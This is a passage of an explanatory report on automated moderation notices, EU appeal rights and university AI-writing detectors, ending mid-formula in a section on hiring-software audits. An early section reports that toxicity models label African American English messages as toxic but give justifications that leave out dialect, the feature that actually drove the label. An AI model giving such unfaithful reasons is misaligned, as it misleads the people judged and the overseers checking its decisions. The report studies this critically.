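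Readability is not evidence that a written reason is accurate. The same model generates the reason, and it can produce a plausible sentence about threats whether or not the word "kill" determined the label. Calabrese and colleagues say that a useful explanation should identify the writer's intent, the abusive words and the target, but note that free text is not guaranteed to include any of these. They also cite a 2023 experiment in which wrong explanations could persuade crowdworkers to change their minds about whether a post was hateful.

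A researcher can test a written reason by changing one feature of the text, much as De-Arteaga and colleagues did with pronouns, and checking whether the label changes and whether the reason mentions that feature. Törnberg came close to this test with paired messages in standard English and African American English (AAE). Nearly all the models he tested labeled the AAE versions toxic more often, but the justifications they produced when prompted rarely mentioned dialect.

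Suppose a model accepts "I am so angry about this plan" in standard English but labels the same message toxic in AAE, giving the writer's hostility as the reason. The writer may be hostile, but was equally hostile in the version the model accepted. Only the dialect changed the label, and the stated reason leaves it out. The writer sees just one label and one reason, so they can't know this and may conclude that the message was too angry.

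Asking the model for a longer reason wouldn't necessarily help, because it could still fail to mention dialect. The site would have to run paired messages through the model, as Törnberg did, and publish how often the label changed.

Written reasons are still useful as justifications. Bordt and colleagues quote the legal scholar Hildebrandt, who holds that data protection law requires companies to justify automated decisions more than to explain how the program works. A moderator hearing an appeal can check whether the comment threatens shop owners and restore it if it doesn't, whatever caused the model's label. But in CK's case against Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice has since required an account of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. A plausible reason that leaves out what drove the decision would arguably not meet that requirement.

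## Notices sent to people whose posts were removed

When a site removes a post, it usually sends the author a short notice that names a rule but doesn't show how each word affected a classifier's score. The reason given might change how the author posts, make the author feel more fairly treated, or help get a mistaken removal undone. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, suppose a newspaper tells a reader that the comment "This plan will kill the high street" broke its rule against threats. The reader may then avoid the word "kill", and may even appreciate a polite message, while the harmless comment stays hidden.

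### What Reddit users did next

Much of the evidence on behaviour comes from Reddit, a site made up of thousands of forums whose moderators often reply publicly to explain why they removed a post. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) studied how these explanations related to users' later behaviour in a sample of 32 million posts. Users who received an explanation had lower odds of having another post removed. They also found that explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

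Moderators chose whom to write to, though. If they wrote to well-meaning newcomers and not to spammers, the newcomers would have broken fewer rules later than the spammers whatever the messages said. A regression can adjust for differences that appear in the data, but not for a moderator's hunch about who is worth writing to.

Explanations may also affect other users who see them. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) examined 85.5 million posts in two large subreddits and found that users who saw an explanation addressed to someone else later posted more than similar users who had not.

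Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019), in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, came closer to isolating cause and effect. They studied ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people state an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Its moderators removed 22,788 comments by hand between January 2015 and March 2018. Comparing a user's behaviour before and after a removal would mislead, because people who post an insult are probably at their angriest and would have calmed down anyway.

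The researchers made use of the moderators' slowness. About 40% of removals took more than two hours, and some users went on commenting in the meantime, having broken a rule but not yet been caught. Srinivasan and colleagues compared each such user's last comment before the removal with the first one after it. To allow for the passing of time, they matched the user with someone whose rule-breaking comment stayed up slightly longer, and looked at that person's comments around the same moment:

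effect = (*c*₁ − *c*₋₁) − (*c*′₁ − *c*′₋₁)

Here *c*₋₁ and *c*₁ are the shares of comments that broke the rules just before and just after the removal, and *c*′₋₁ and *c*′₁ are the same shares for the matched users, whose comments were still up.

Removal reduced rule-breaking in a person's next comment, both in the same discussion (1,139 matched pairs) and elsewhere in the forum (775 pairs). Swearing also fell in the simple before-and-after comparison, but the matched comparison gave no evidence that removals caused the fall. It also did not show that removals made people more persuasive or more engaged.

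Moderators usually replied to a removed comment with the reason and instructions for appealing, so the study measures the combined effect of removal and notice. It covers only people who stayed, and users who had a comment removed left the forum at somewhat higher rates than others. Srinivasan and colleagues also assume, in a footnote, that moderators never removed a harmless comment. If moderators did remove harmless comments, the study would count a user who learned to avoid a subject as having improved.

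### Nearly 12 million notices

*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, distinguishes between falling silent and following the rules. It covers 11,795,036 moderation notices that 9.3 million Reddit users received between 2021 and 2025. It classified senders with "bot" or "auto" in their usernames as bots, those with "modteam" as shared team accounts, and all others as people.

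The researchers scored each user on three kinds of response. Self-censorship means a steep drop in posting. If *x* is the natural logarithm of the number of posts after the notice divided by the number before it (counting the removed one), then

*P*(self-censorship) = 1 / (1 + e^(1.443(*x* + 1.846)))

For a user who had written 20 posts, including the removed one, the formula gives these values:

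| Posts in the period after the notice | Probability of self-censorship |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.84 |

Resistance means that moderators keep removing what the user posts. Its probability reaches 0.5 when further removals make up half of the user's later activity, and is close to zero when they make up a fifth. Compliance is whatever remains:

*P*(compliance) = (1 − *P*(self-censorship)) × (1 − *P*(resistance))

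So a "compliant" user is one who neither went quiet nor had an unusually large share of later posts removed. Someone who changed nothing would qualify if moderators happened to remove few of their later posts.

People complied most and self-censored least after notices from bots. The average probability of self-censorship was 0.072 lower after a bot's notice than after a named person's, and 0.085 lower than after a team account's. The gap was small for formatting mistakes and larger for harmful or illegal content. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take a machine's notice less personally, and that an appeal to a team account feels impossible because no particular person seems to be behind it.

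Software also measured the style of each message. Longer, more elaborate messages were associated with more resistance, and the link was much stronger for serious violations. The slope was 0.19 for problems with an account, 0.80 for low-quality posts and 0.90 for harmful or illegal content. Messages that explained causes were associated with less resistance overall, so giving a reason was apparently not what annoyed people. Zhou and colleagues think a long justification signals that the matter is grave and provokes defiance. But moderators may also write the longest messages to people they already expect trouble from, and these data can't distinguish the two explanations. The researchers tested 480 combinations of style and context, and 33 remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

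### What these results say about classifiers

Bots sent 86% of the notices, but many Reddit bots follow fixed rules rather than learning from labelled examples. More than half of the bots' notices concerned the user's account, for example because it was too new or had too little "karma", the points that other users award. Another 18% concerned formatting. Only 0.5% concerned harmful or illegal content, compared with 7% of the notices from team accounts.

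When a rule requires accounts to be a week old, users can comply by waiting, without learning anything, and they have little to dispute. But when a toxicity classifier misreads a post, the notice names a rule that the post didn't break, so the apparent advantage of bots may not apply in that case.

Compliance also doesn't show that the removal was right. Suppose a classifier keeps removing someone's friendly posts in African American English, and they switch to standard English to avoid removals. Under the study's definition, this counts as compliance. Another author reads a detailed notice, sees that the accusation is false and keeps writing as before, so the classifier removes more posts. This counts as resistance. A site that shortened its notices to reduce resistance might withhold information the second author needs to appeal.

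Randomised trials avoid the problem of moderators choosing who gets a notice, but few have tested notices sent after a removal. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two trials with 200,000 users of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, in which filtering offensive content changed how visible it was but not how users behaved. The paper also describes an earlier trial on Twitter in which a prompt asked people to reconsider an offensive reply before sending it. They sent fewer such replies at the time and wrote fewer offensive tweets later. Such a prompt also leaves the decision with the writer, who can ignore it if the software wrongly flagged the reply.

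### Whether people feel fairly treated

Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators had removed their posts. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand why it happened. Those who had received an explanation or read the forum's guidelines were more likely to think the removal was fair and to say they would post again. People who read guidelines may already be more sympathetic to moderators, so this doesn't prove that the explanation changed anyone's mind.

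*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment in which participants faced an unfavourable moderation decision by an algorithm. The researchers compared several forms of appeal with no appeal. None of the forms improved participants' views of the system's fairness, accountability or trustworthiness, or their sense of control.

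Participants' appeals help to explain this. Participants disputed the decision itself, but they also objected to the purpose of moderation, to automation and to the system's inconsistency. An appeal form can't resolve those objections. The experiment measured impressions of the process, so it doesn't show that appeals are useless to someone whose post is restored.

Knowing the reason may not be enough to get a decision reversed. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) begins with Lance Brown Eyes, who had a good idea why Facebook had suspended his account. The company then required users to use their real names. A better explanation of the policy would not have helped him, because he needed someone at Facebook to accept that Brown Eyes was his name.

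### Reasons and complaints under EU law

In the European Union, the right to a reason comes with a right to challenge the decision. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives people whose posts or accounts a service has restricted the following rights:

| Article | What the user gets | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | A "clear and specific" statement of reasons | The service that imposed the restriction |
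| 20 | An internal complaint, which the platform must uphold if it shows that the post broke no law or rule | The platform, under the supervision of qualified staff and not by automated means alone |
| 21 | Review by a certified dispute body outside the platform | The outside body, whose decision does not bind the platform |

A statement of reasons must state the restriction, the facts behind it, any use of automation, the law or rule that the post allegedly broke and the ways to challenge the decision. It does not have to include a score, a threshold or the words that most affected the result. A notice saying that software found that a comment broke a rule against threats could therefore be lawful and still leave the author unsure why the comment was classified that way.

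Article 17 covers all hosting services, but Articles 20 and 21 cover only online platforms. According to the act's preamble, a newspaper's comment section may be too minor a feature to make the newspaper a platform. So the reader who wrote about the high street could probably demand a reason but would have no legal right to a complaint procedure. If Facebook or TikTok removed the same comment, the reader would have both rights. Even there, the complaint goes first to the company that removed the post, much as an accused student's case usually goes first to the university.

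### The public database of statements

Platforms must also send their statements of reasons to a public database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. The eight largest social media platforms submitted 630 million statements in the second half of 2025. Each entry has fields for details such as the type of content, the ground for the decision and whether the platform used automation, but it does not include the post itself. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which examined 25 entries, notes that the database has to exclude personal data and is meant to provide transparency on a large scale.

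Affected users therefore can't look up decisions in the database, and researchers can't check whether a removal was correct. If the entries were accurate, the database could still show how much platforms remove, how fast, and how much they rely on software. *Automated Transparency* (2024) found early on that the database's structure left platforms a lot of discretion over what they reported.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the entries for late 2025 against the reports that the same companies must publish in a standard format. The two should describe the same decisions. These are the numbers of actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their own rules:

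| Platform | In the database | In the company's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

X's entries were the least believable. The company submitted about 218,000 statements, all about supposedly illegal content, and marked almost every one as concerning "synthetic media". It reported that people made practically all of these decisions without automation, on the day the content appeared. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an earlier audit, also found serious inconsistencies in X's data. Yet X's published report was among the best of the eight, and Trujillo and colleagues suggest that separate teams prepare the report and the database entries.

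The information on automation is unreliable at other companies too. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their statements in the database as fully automated. TikTok marked 91% of its statements that way. Sorting the entries by this field would therefore not reliably show whether classifiers make more mistakes than people.

Companies must also report how accurate their automated systems are in each official EU language, which would help reveal a classifier that works badly in one of them. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. X covered seven, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead.

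### How many decisions platforms reverse

Platforms reverse many of their decisions when users complain. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users challenged 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures, and that platforms reversed 30% of them. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a tally of the very large platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, counts 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome, of which platforms upheld 39.1% at least in part. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints and did not disclose the outcomes.

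The rates differ widely between companies. TikTok reversed 46.2% of the decisions that users challenged, Snapchat 11.8% and YouTube 9.6%. The shopping site SHEIN reversed 93.5%. These totals include product listings and videos as well as written posts. On Tumblr, a smaller blogging platform, users won 3,488 appeals and lost 3,935, according to Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters*.

People with a good case are more likely to complain, so none of these percentages is the share of all removals that were wrong. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them by mistake. If half of the people whose posts were wrongly removed complain, and 5% of the others do, the platform receives 50 justified complaints and 45 unjustified ones. It would reverse 53% of the challenged decisions, although only 10% of its removals were mistakes. The other 50 harmless posts would stay down because nobody complained.

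Reversals can still help check a company's claims. TikTok reports a precision of 97.6% for its automated moderation, so 2.4% of what the system flags is a mistake. In the same half-year, it reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints, or 2.8% of the 258.7 million actions in its report. Since most people never complain, the true error rate seems to be higher than 2.4%. The comparison is rough because some complaints concern older decisions or come from people who wanted a post taken down.

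Complaining also carries a risk, because platforms may suspend people who repeatedly file clearly unfounded complaints. They did so 1.65 million times in those six months, nearly always on YouTube. If a classifier keeps flagging a user's harmless posts, the user has to complain repeatedly, and a platform that rejects nine in ten complaints may mistake some justified ones for unfounded ones.

### Outside dispute bodies

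Very few people take their dispute to an outside body. The tally counts 14,989 such disputes in late 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. Many users may not know they have this option. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) calls these bodies "Europe's best-kept secret" and blames the platforms, which are legally required to tell users about them.

Users who do go to an outside body usually get a ruling in their favour, but the body often decides without seeing the post. If a platform doesn't send it, Appeals Centre Europe may rule for the user by default, and it did so in 72% of its decisions in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report a high success rate for users at another body, User Rights, where two of them work. Missing information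 also decided 66% of the disputes there over restricted content in which the platform should have supplied the post.

| Decisions counted | Share against the platform |
|---|---|
| All outside bodies, from platforms' reports, late 2025 (7,770 decisions) | 85.5% |
| User Rights, 2025 | 84.4% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, including defaults (10,285) | 88% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, after seeing the content (2,907) | 59% |
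| Appeals Centre Europe, removed posts it had seen (591) | 52% |

The last row is the most relevant to people whose posts were removed, and it is far below the headline figures. Most of the 59% are cases in which someone wanted a post taken down that the platform had left up. For hate speech, the centre disagreed with 45% of the removals it reviewed and with 70% of the decisions to leave a post up. The reviewers applied the platforms' own policies, so their decisions don't test whether those policies are good.

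A favourable ruling may also have no effect, because platforms only have to engage with these bodies in good faith. Eder and colleagues report that the outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok and about 13% at Meta's platforms. Users got what they asked for in 69% of cases at TikTok and under 7% at Meta. Appeals Centre Europe still lacks consistent data on whether platforms carry out its decisions. MLex's *Very large platforms' user reporting actively monitored, EU commission says* (2026) reports that the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, answered a question about user reporting and redress in February 2026 by pointing to ongoing actions against Facebook, Instagram and X.

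Some users get their posts back. A Czech photographer complained to the centre in December 2025 about a nude picture that Facebook had removed even though the nipples were blurred, as Facebook's rules require. The centre ruled for the photographer, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026. The centre takes 65 days on average to decide, and such delays matter more for a comment on current news than for a photograph.

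Restoring one post also leaves the classifier unchanged. If the software removed a comment because of the word "kill", it will remove the next one like it, and that author will have to complain too. Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms could use the outside bodies' reasoning to adjust their automated thresholds, but they give no example of one that has.

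## Students flagged by AI-writing detectors

AI-writing detectors are text classifiers that estimate whether a language model wrote a text. A university that accuses a student of handing in an AI-written essay may withhold the student's results for months while it investigates, sometimes based only on a percentage from a detector. The companies that sell detectors to universities generally keep their training data and code secret.

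### How detectors work

One approach measures how predictable a text is. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and a text full of likely words has low perplexity. For *n* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a student writes "Tourism plays an important role in", and a model gives the last four words probabilities of 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8. The perplexity of those four words is 1.6. If the student had ended with "a crooked hand in" instead, the probabilities might be 0.5, 0.001, 0.05 and 0.4, and the perplexity 17.8. Language models tend to pick likely words, so a detector that uses perplexity treats a low score as a sign of AI. But people who learned English from textbooks also write "plays an important role in", so a low score is not evidence of who wrote the text.

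Other detectors are classifiers trained, like toxicity classifiers, on labelled examples, in this case texts marked "human" or "AI". These labels are more reliable than toxicity labels because the developer usually knows where each text came from. The classifier can still learn any feature that happens to separate the two groups, including a formal style. According to the research group Epoch AI, the detector GPTZero relies on perplexity and how much perplexity varies across a text, while its competitors Pangram and Originality.ai are trained classifiers. Pangram's developer uses hard-negative mining, in which it finds human texts that the classifier mislabels as AI and trains the classifier on them.

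### What the teacher and the student see

Turnitin, a company whose plagiarism checker many universities use, added an AI detector in 2023. Its plagiarism reports show a suspicious passage next to the source it matches, so the teacher and the student can compare them. Its AI reports give a percentage and highlight some of the text, but provide no source to compare it with.

Bergin (2025), in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, describes a student paramedic at Australian Catholic University whose AI-detection report attributed 84% of an essay to AI. The student asked for more evidence and received a copy of the same essay without the highlighting. At some universities, students cannot see the AI report at all. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reports that writers outside universities were also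 left wondering what had triggered the result after editors ran their work through detectors.

### Non-native writers in 2023

The best-known evidence against detectors dates from the months after ChatGPT's release. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18 of them. Those 18 had lower perplexity than the rest, meaning their words were easier for a language model to predict.

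The researchers then had ChatGPT change the essays' vocabulary. When it made the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, their false positive rate fell to 12%. When it simplified the American essays, their false positive rate rose to 57%. This is much better evidence than the first comparison, where the two groups of essays differed in topic and writers' age as well as in language.

The study was small, and most of its detectors relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019. It still shows clearly how detection based on perplexity goes wrong, but its 61% figure can't be assumed to hold for the products on sale now.

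### Tests of current detectors

Vendors have replied that the technology has improved. In *Yes, AI detection can be accurate*, Pangram complains that leading universities had come to regard detection as impossible or even "snake oil". The company has advertised a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. Turnitin claims a rate of 1% to 2%, according to Washington State University, but also warns that its reports may be wrong and should not be the sole basis for action against a student.

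Independent testing supports part of the vendors' case. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that Pangram was the only detector tested that could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where they work, the study used about 2,000 human-written passages from blogs, reviews, news, novels and résumés, so it did not cover student essays.

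Four tests from 2026 used texts written before ChatGPT existed, when AI help was very unlikely. Epoch AI took passages by established bloggers, short-story writers and scientists. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used a standard benchmark, and *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used abstracts of scholarly papers. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) used the most relevant material, essays submitted with applications to an American master's programme.

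| Human texts | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: 495 passages | None | None |
| *Synthetic Sources?*: 200 texts | None | None |
| Karr and colleagues: 306 abstracts from 2013–15 | None | None |
| Isley and colleagues: essays from 2020–22, "AI" label | 0.0–0.1% a year | 0.1–0.3% a year |
| The same essays, counting "mixed" labels too | 1.4–2.8% a year | 0.6–1.0% a year |

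Isley and colleagues found no sign that the detectors made more mistakes with international applicants or with people who had taken an English test. That weakens the 2023 finding considerably, at least for these two products and for applicants whose English was good enough to apply to a competitive programme. Originality.ai did worse in Epoch AI's test, flagging 19 of the 495 passages, 16 of them fiction.

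The first three rows total 1,001 human texts with no errors. If the actual false positive rate were 0.3%, tests of this size would still produce no errors about 5% of the time, so they can't confirm a rate of 1 in 10,000. Confirming that rate would take roughly 30,000 texts without an error. The last row matters to students because a teacher may treat a "mixed" label as an accusation. In the 2022 applications, 11.9% of applicants had at least one essay that Pangram labelled "AI" or "mixed".

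None of these four tests included Turnitin, the detector in the university cases below.

### AI editing and disguised text

Karr and colleagues also had a language model reword the abstracts from 2013–15, telling it to improve the prose and make it sound more human. Pangram flagged 64% of the results and GPTZero 38%. A model did rework the wording, so these flags aren't mistakes in the usual sense. But the ideas were still the authors' own, and some universities allow this kind of help. A detector may identify AI wording accurately and still lack construct validity as a measure of cheating.

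In 2023, having ChatGPT polish an essay protected a non-native writer from false flags. Today it could well cause one.

Karr and colleagues then put all their texts through a "humanizer", a program that rewords AI text to evade detection. Afterwards, Pangram and GPTZero flagged fewer than 4% of the AI-written texts. The researchers tried only one humanizer and did not check whether its output still made sense. Even so, a student who asks a chatbot to tidy up a paragraph may be more likely to be flagged than one who has it write the whole essay and then pays for a humanizer. Cheaper ways of evading detection work less well. When Epoch AI showed language models five samples of an author's writing and asked for an imitation, the three detectors missed 10% to 18% of the results.

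Pangram flagged 27% of theology abstracts and 2% of chemistry abstracts published in 2023–25. Theologians may use AI more, or their prose may look more like AI's. Nobody can tell which from the scores.

### Washington State's 1,485 false flags

Washington State University cancelled Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, Vice Provost Davis (2026) told instructors that the university had run 148,547 assessments through the detector in autumn 2024. Davis wrote that even at a false positive rate of 1%, the detector had probably flagged almost 1,485 of them wrongly.

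The multiplication is right, but it applies the 1% false positive rate to every assessment, when only human-written ones can be false positives. If AI wrote 30% of the assessments, people wrote 103,983, and the detector would have flagged about 1,040 of those.

An instructor looking at a flag needs a different figure, the share of flags that are false. It can be calculated with the formula given earlier for the newspaper's comment filter. In the table, *f* is the detector's false positive rate, and the detector is assumed to catch 90% of AI texts.

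| Assessments written by AI | Wrongly flagged at *f* = 1% | Rightly flagged | Share of flags that are false | Share if *f* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,471 | 1,337 | 52% | 10% |
| 5% | 1,411 | 6,685 | 17% | 2% |
| 10% | 1,337 | 13,369 | 9% | 1% |
| 30% | 1,040 | 40,108 | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 743 | 66,846 | 1.1% | 0.1% |

When few students use AI, a flag is correct only slightly more than half the time, but a flag from the same detector is much more reliable when many do. The lower rows, where more students use AI, are probably closer to the truth now. Turnitin found some AI writing in 53.6% of Australian submissions between October 2025 and April 2026, according to InDaily's *More than half of university assignments use AI. How should unis respond?* (2026), and GPTZero flagged 29% of the application essays from 2025. Both figures come from detectors, so they include the detectors'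 errors.

The number of wrongly flagged assessments falls much more slowly than their share of all flags. Washington State tells instructors to decide whether it is more likely than not that a student broke the rules. In the 30% row, a flag alone would easily meet that standard, because 97.5% of flags are right. But if the university had acted on every flag, it would still have made about 1,040 false accusations in one term. It would also have accused students who had permission to use AI. If instructors had allowed a tenth of the AI use in that row, another 4,011 flags would concern work that broke no rule.

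A student's risk of being falsely flagged also grows with each essay submitted. Someone who submits 40 honest essays during a degree has a 33% chance of at least one false flag if the detector's false-positive rate is 1%, and a 4% chance if it is 0.1%. These figures assume that errors are random. If errors depend on a person's writing style, some students will be falsely flagged several times while others never are.

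People also confuse the false positive rate with the chance that a person wrote a flagged text. *Scanning for Pangram errors*, a blog post by the organiser of a romance readers' group, makes this mistake with Pangram's advertised rate of 1 in 10,000. If AI had written 1% of the books the group checked, the chance that a person wrote a flagged book would be about 1 in 90, even with a false positive rate of exactly 1 in 10,000.

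### Hearings and faculty objections at Washington State

Davis's second argument was that a third of the hearing board's AI cases between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's result was the only evidence. The university didn't accept a detector's result as sole evidence, so the board didn't have to decide who wrote the essays, and the figure doesn't mean that a third of the students were innocent. According to Washington State University's *Detecting and Reporting Misconduct Related to Generative AI*, the board hears students who appeal against an instructor's decision, so the figure also leaves out those who accepted it. Davis did not say how many cases there were.

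The third argument was that only instructors could see the report, so a student could not learn of a high score and explain it before the instructor became suspicious.

Some faculty members objected. *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, a post on the faculty forum, points out that the memo justified the cancellation largely by the use of a score as sole evidence, which the university had already banned. Some instructors had used the detector to decide when to look further, for instance by comparing an essay with the student's earlier work. They now had to police AI use in online and writing-heavy courses without it, while the university was buying and promoting AI products. The post also asks for the data behind Davis's statement that false accusations were causing growing distress, and asks why nobody had consulted the Faculty Senate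 before the mid-semester change.

The published response concedes that instructors should have had more notice and explains that the subscription renewal date forced the timing. It gives no data on distress.

The hearing results show that in a third of the contested cases an instructor had relied on the score alone despite the ban, so the ban protected students only if they appealed. This undercuts the instructors' main point, although they are right that a flag is not an accusation and that 1,485 flags could have led to very few hearings.

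### Australian Catholic University and Waterloo

Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents that Bergin cites. The university called those figures "substantially overstated" but gave no others. It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation and had immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the sole evidence. Emails and documents obtained by the Australian broadcaster ABC suggest that the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone.

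The university took six months to clear Madeleine, a nursing student, and meanwhile her transcript read "results withheld". She did not get a graduate position and believes the transcript was part of the reason. The university also made other students hand over handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice it says it has stopped.

Australian Catholic University switched the detector off in March 2025, at first as a pilot, but accusations continued. That September, a student complained online of being accused of using AI to write down a patient's heart rate.

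The University of Waterloo in Canada also withdrew Turnitin's AI detector, in September 2025. In the university's own trials, the detector had more than once rated human writing as 100% AI-generated. The university's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) also cites bias against non-native speakers and the cost in US dollars, and states that no product on the market can effectively identify AI writing. The last claim goes too far, because Pangram and GPTZero have performed well on undisguised text. Other universities have kept Turnitin's detector. The University of Melbourne describes it as only one piece of evidence, according to its student union, UMSU.

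Withdrawing a detector leaves teachers with their own judgment, which may be worse. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate essays, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. When the officers leaned towards judging an essay AI-written, their judgment matched GPTZero's classification only 68% of the time. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected. A student marked down on suspicion alone has no detector report to dispute and may never learn the reason.

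### Newby v. Adelphi University

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, handed in a history essay. Newby is autistic and had worked on the essay with a tutor from the university's support programme. Turnitin's detector gave it an AI score of 100%, and the professor graded it zero and reported him. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which both put the chance of AI writing at 0%. The university found him responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop.

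The professor then emailed Newby to say he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision. Instead, he wrote, the system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they objected again. He advised Newby to tell the office that AI had not written the essay. Newby appealed, and the official who had issued the finding rejected the appeal two days later.

His family hired a lawyer and sued. In January 2026 a state court annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear his record. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the court found he had not used AI. Judge Marber's decision in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026) contains no such finding, and none on the accuracy of Turnitin's detector. It has four grounds:

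- The professor's email undermined the accusation on which everything else depended.
- Adelphi had not let Newby bring an adviser of his choice, as its own code promised.
- It had not considered the results from the other two detectors.
- The same official had decided the case and the appeal.

The case is therefore a precedent about procedure. A university that followed its own rules, and whose professor stood by the report, might have won with the same score of 100%. Under the third ground, detector results still count as evidence to be weighed, although one score of 100% and two of 0% show only that at least one detector was badly wrong. Newby's name was cleared 14 months after the accusation, and a student whose family could not pay a lawyer would probably have attended the workshop instead of suing.

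### Whether open code and data would have helped

Many detectors are free to download, and on average these perform worse than the others. In Jabarian and Imas's study, open-source detectors wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's brief of the same title (2025). In *Style as a Confound* (2026), Park, Jeong and Kim ran 13 public detectors on human-written documents that non-native speakers sent to an editing company between 2018 and 2022.

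| Public detector | Type | Human-written documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Predictability | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 93.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Predictability, newer method | 25.2% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7% |
| Binoculars | Compares two models' predictions | 0.0% |

The researchers applied a threshold of 0.5 to all 13 detectors. It suits some of them badly, so the highest flagging rates partly reflect the threshold. But Binoculars and Log-rank are equally open, and one would have flagged almost nobody while the other would have flagged everybody.

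Openness did help to show what the scores respond to. Park and colleagues also scored the same documents after professional editors had corrected them. MAGE's false positive rate fell to 7.6%, and Fast-DetectGPT's rose to 31.6%. The authors and the content were the same, so style alone had moved the scores, and in opposite directions. (One of the three researchers works for the editing company, which has an interest in the subject.)

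Pangram has also released an open model, and outside researchers found that its error rate depends heavily on the text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content (2026)* reports that at a setting meant to produce 1% false positives, the model flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages in a control sample and 28.5% of bilingual ones. These rates are somewhat too high, because the researchers counted any AI text in the sample as an error. Web pages aren't essays, and the commercial version may do better. Still, an error rate measured on a benchmark doesn't carry over to every kind of writing.

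With Turnitin's code and weights, Newby could have reproduced the 100% score and perhaps learned which sentences had raised it, but this would not have shown who wrote them. He could have made a stronger case by running the detector on essays he had written under supervision. If it flagged those too, its score for the history essay would be weak evidence against him. He needed access to the detector for this test, but its source code would not have helped. Researchers tested Pangram and GPTZero in the same way, by submitting texts and counting the errors.

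An accused student would be helped most by seeing the detector's report and its error rates for student essays, which would require less disclosure than publishing the code. The error rates would need to be broken down by group and tied to a dated version, since vendors can update a detector without notice. Public weights would also let a university run the detector on its own computers and avoid sending students' work to an outside company, a privacy risk that Davis also raises. Publishing the weights would help makers of humanizers too, but secrecy isn't preventing much evasion, since detection of disguised text was already below 4% in Karr and colleagues' test.

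Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories and the student's own account of the work before deciding anything. This evidence bears directly on who wrote an essay, but a university that asks for it only after a flag puts the burden of proof on the student. The student paramedic submitted dozens of pages of such evidence in response to one highlighted report.

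## Published bias audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a rule that employers who use software to screen applicants must publish figures showing how men, women and different ethnic groups fare. The vendor can keep its code and training data secret. These figures are similar to the error rates that would help accused students.

### How software ranks résumés

One common design uses a language model to turn the job advertisement and each résumé into long lists of numbers, called embeddings. Texts with similar content get similar lists. The software then scores a résumé *r* against an advertisement *j* by the angle between their lists:

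similarity = (*r* · *j*) / (|*r*| |*j*|)

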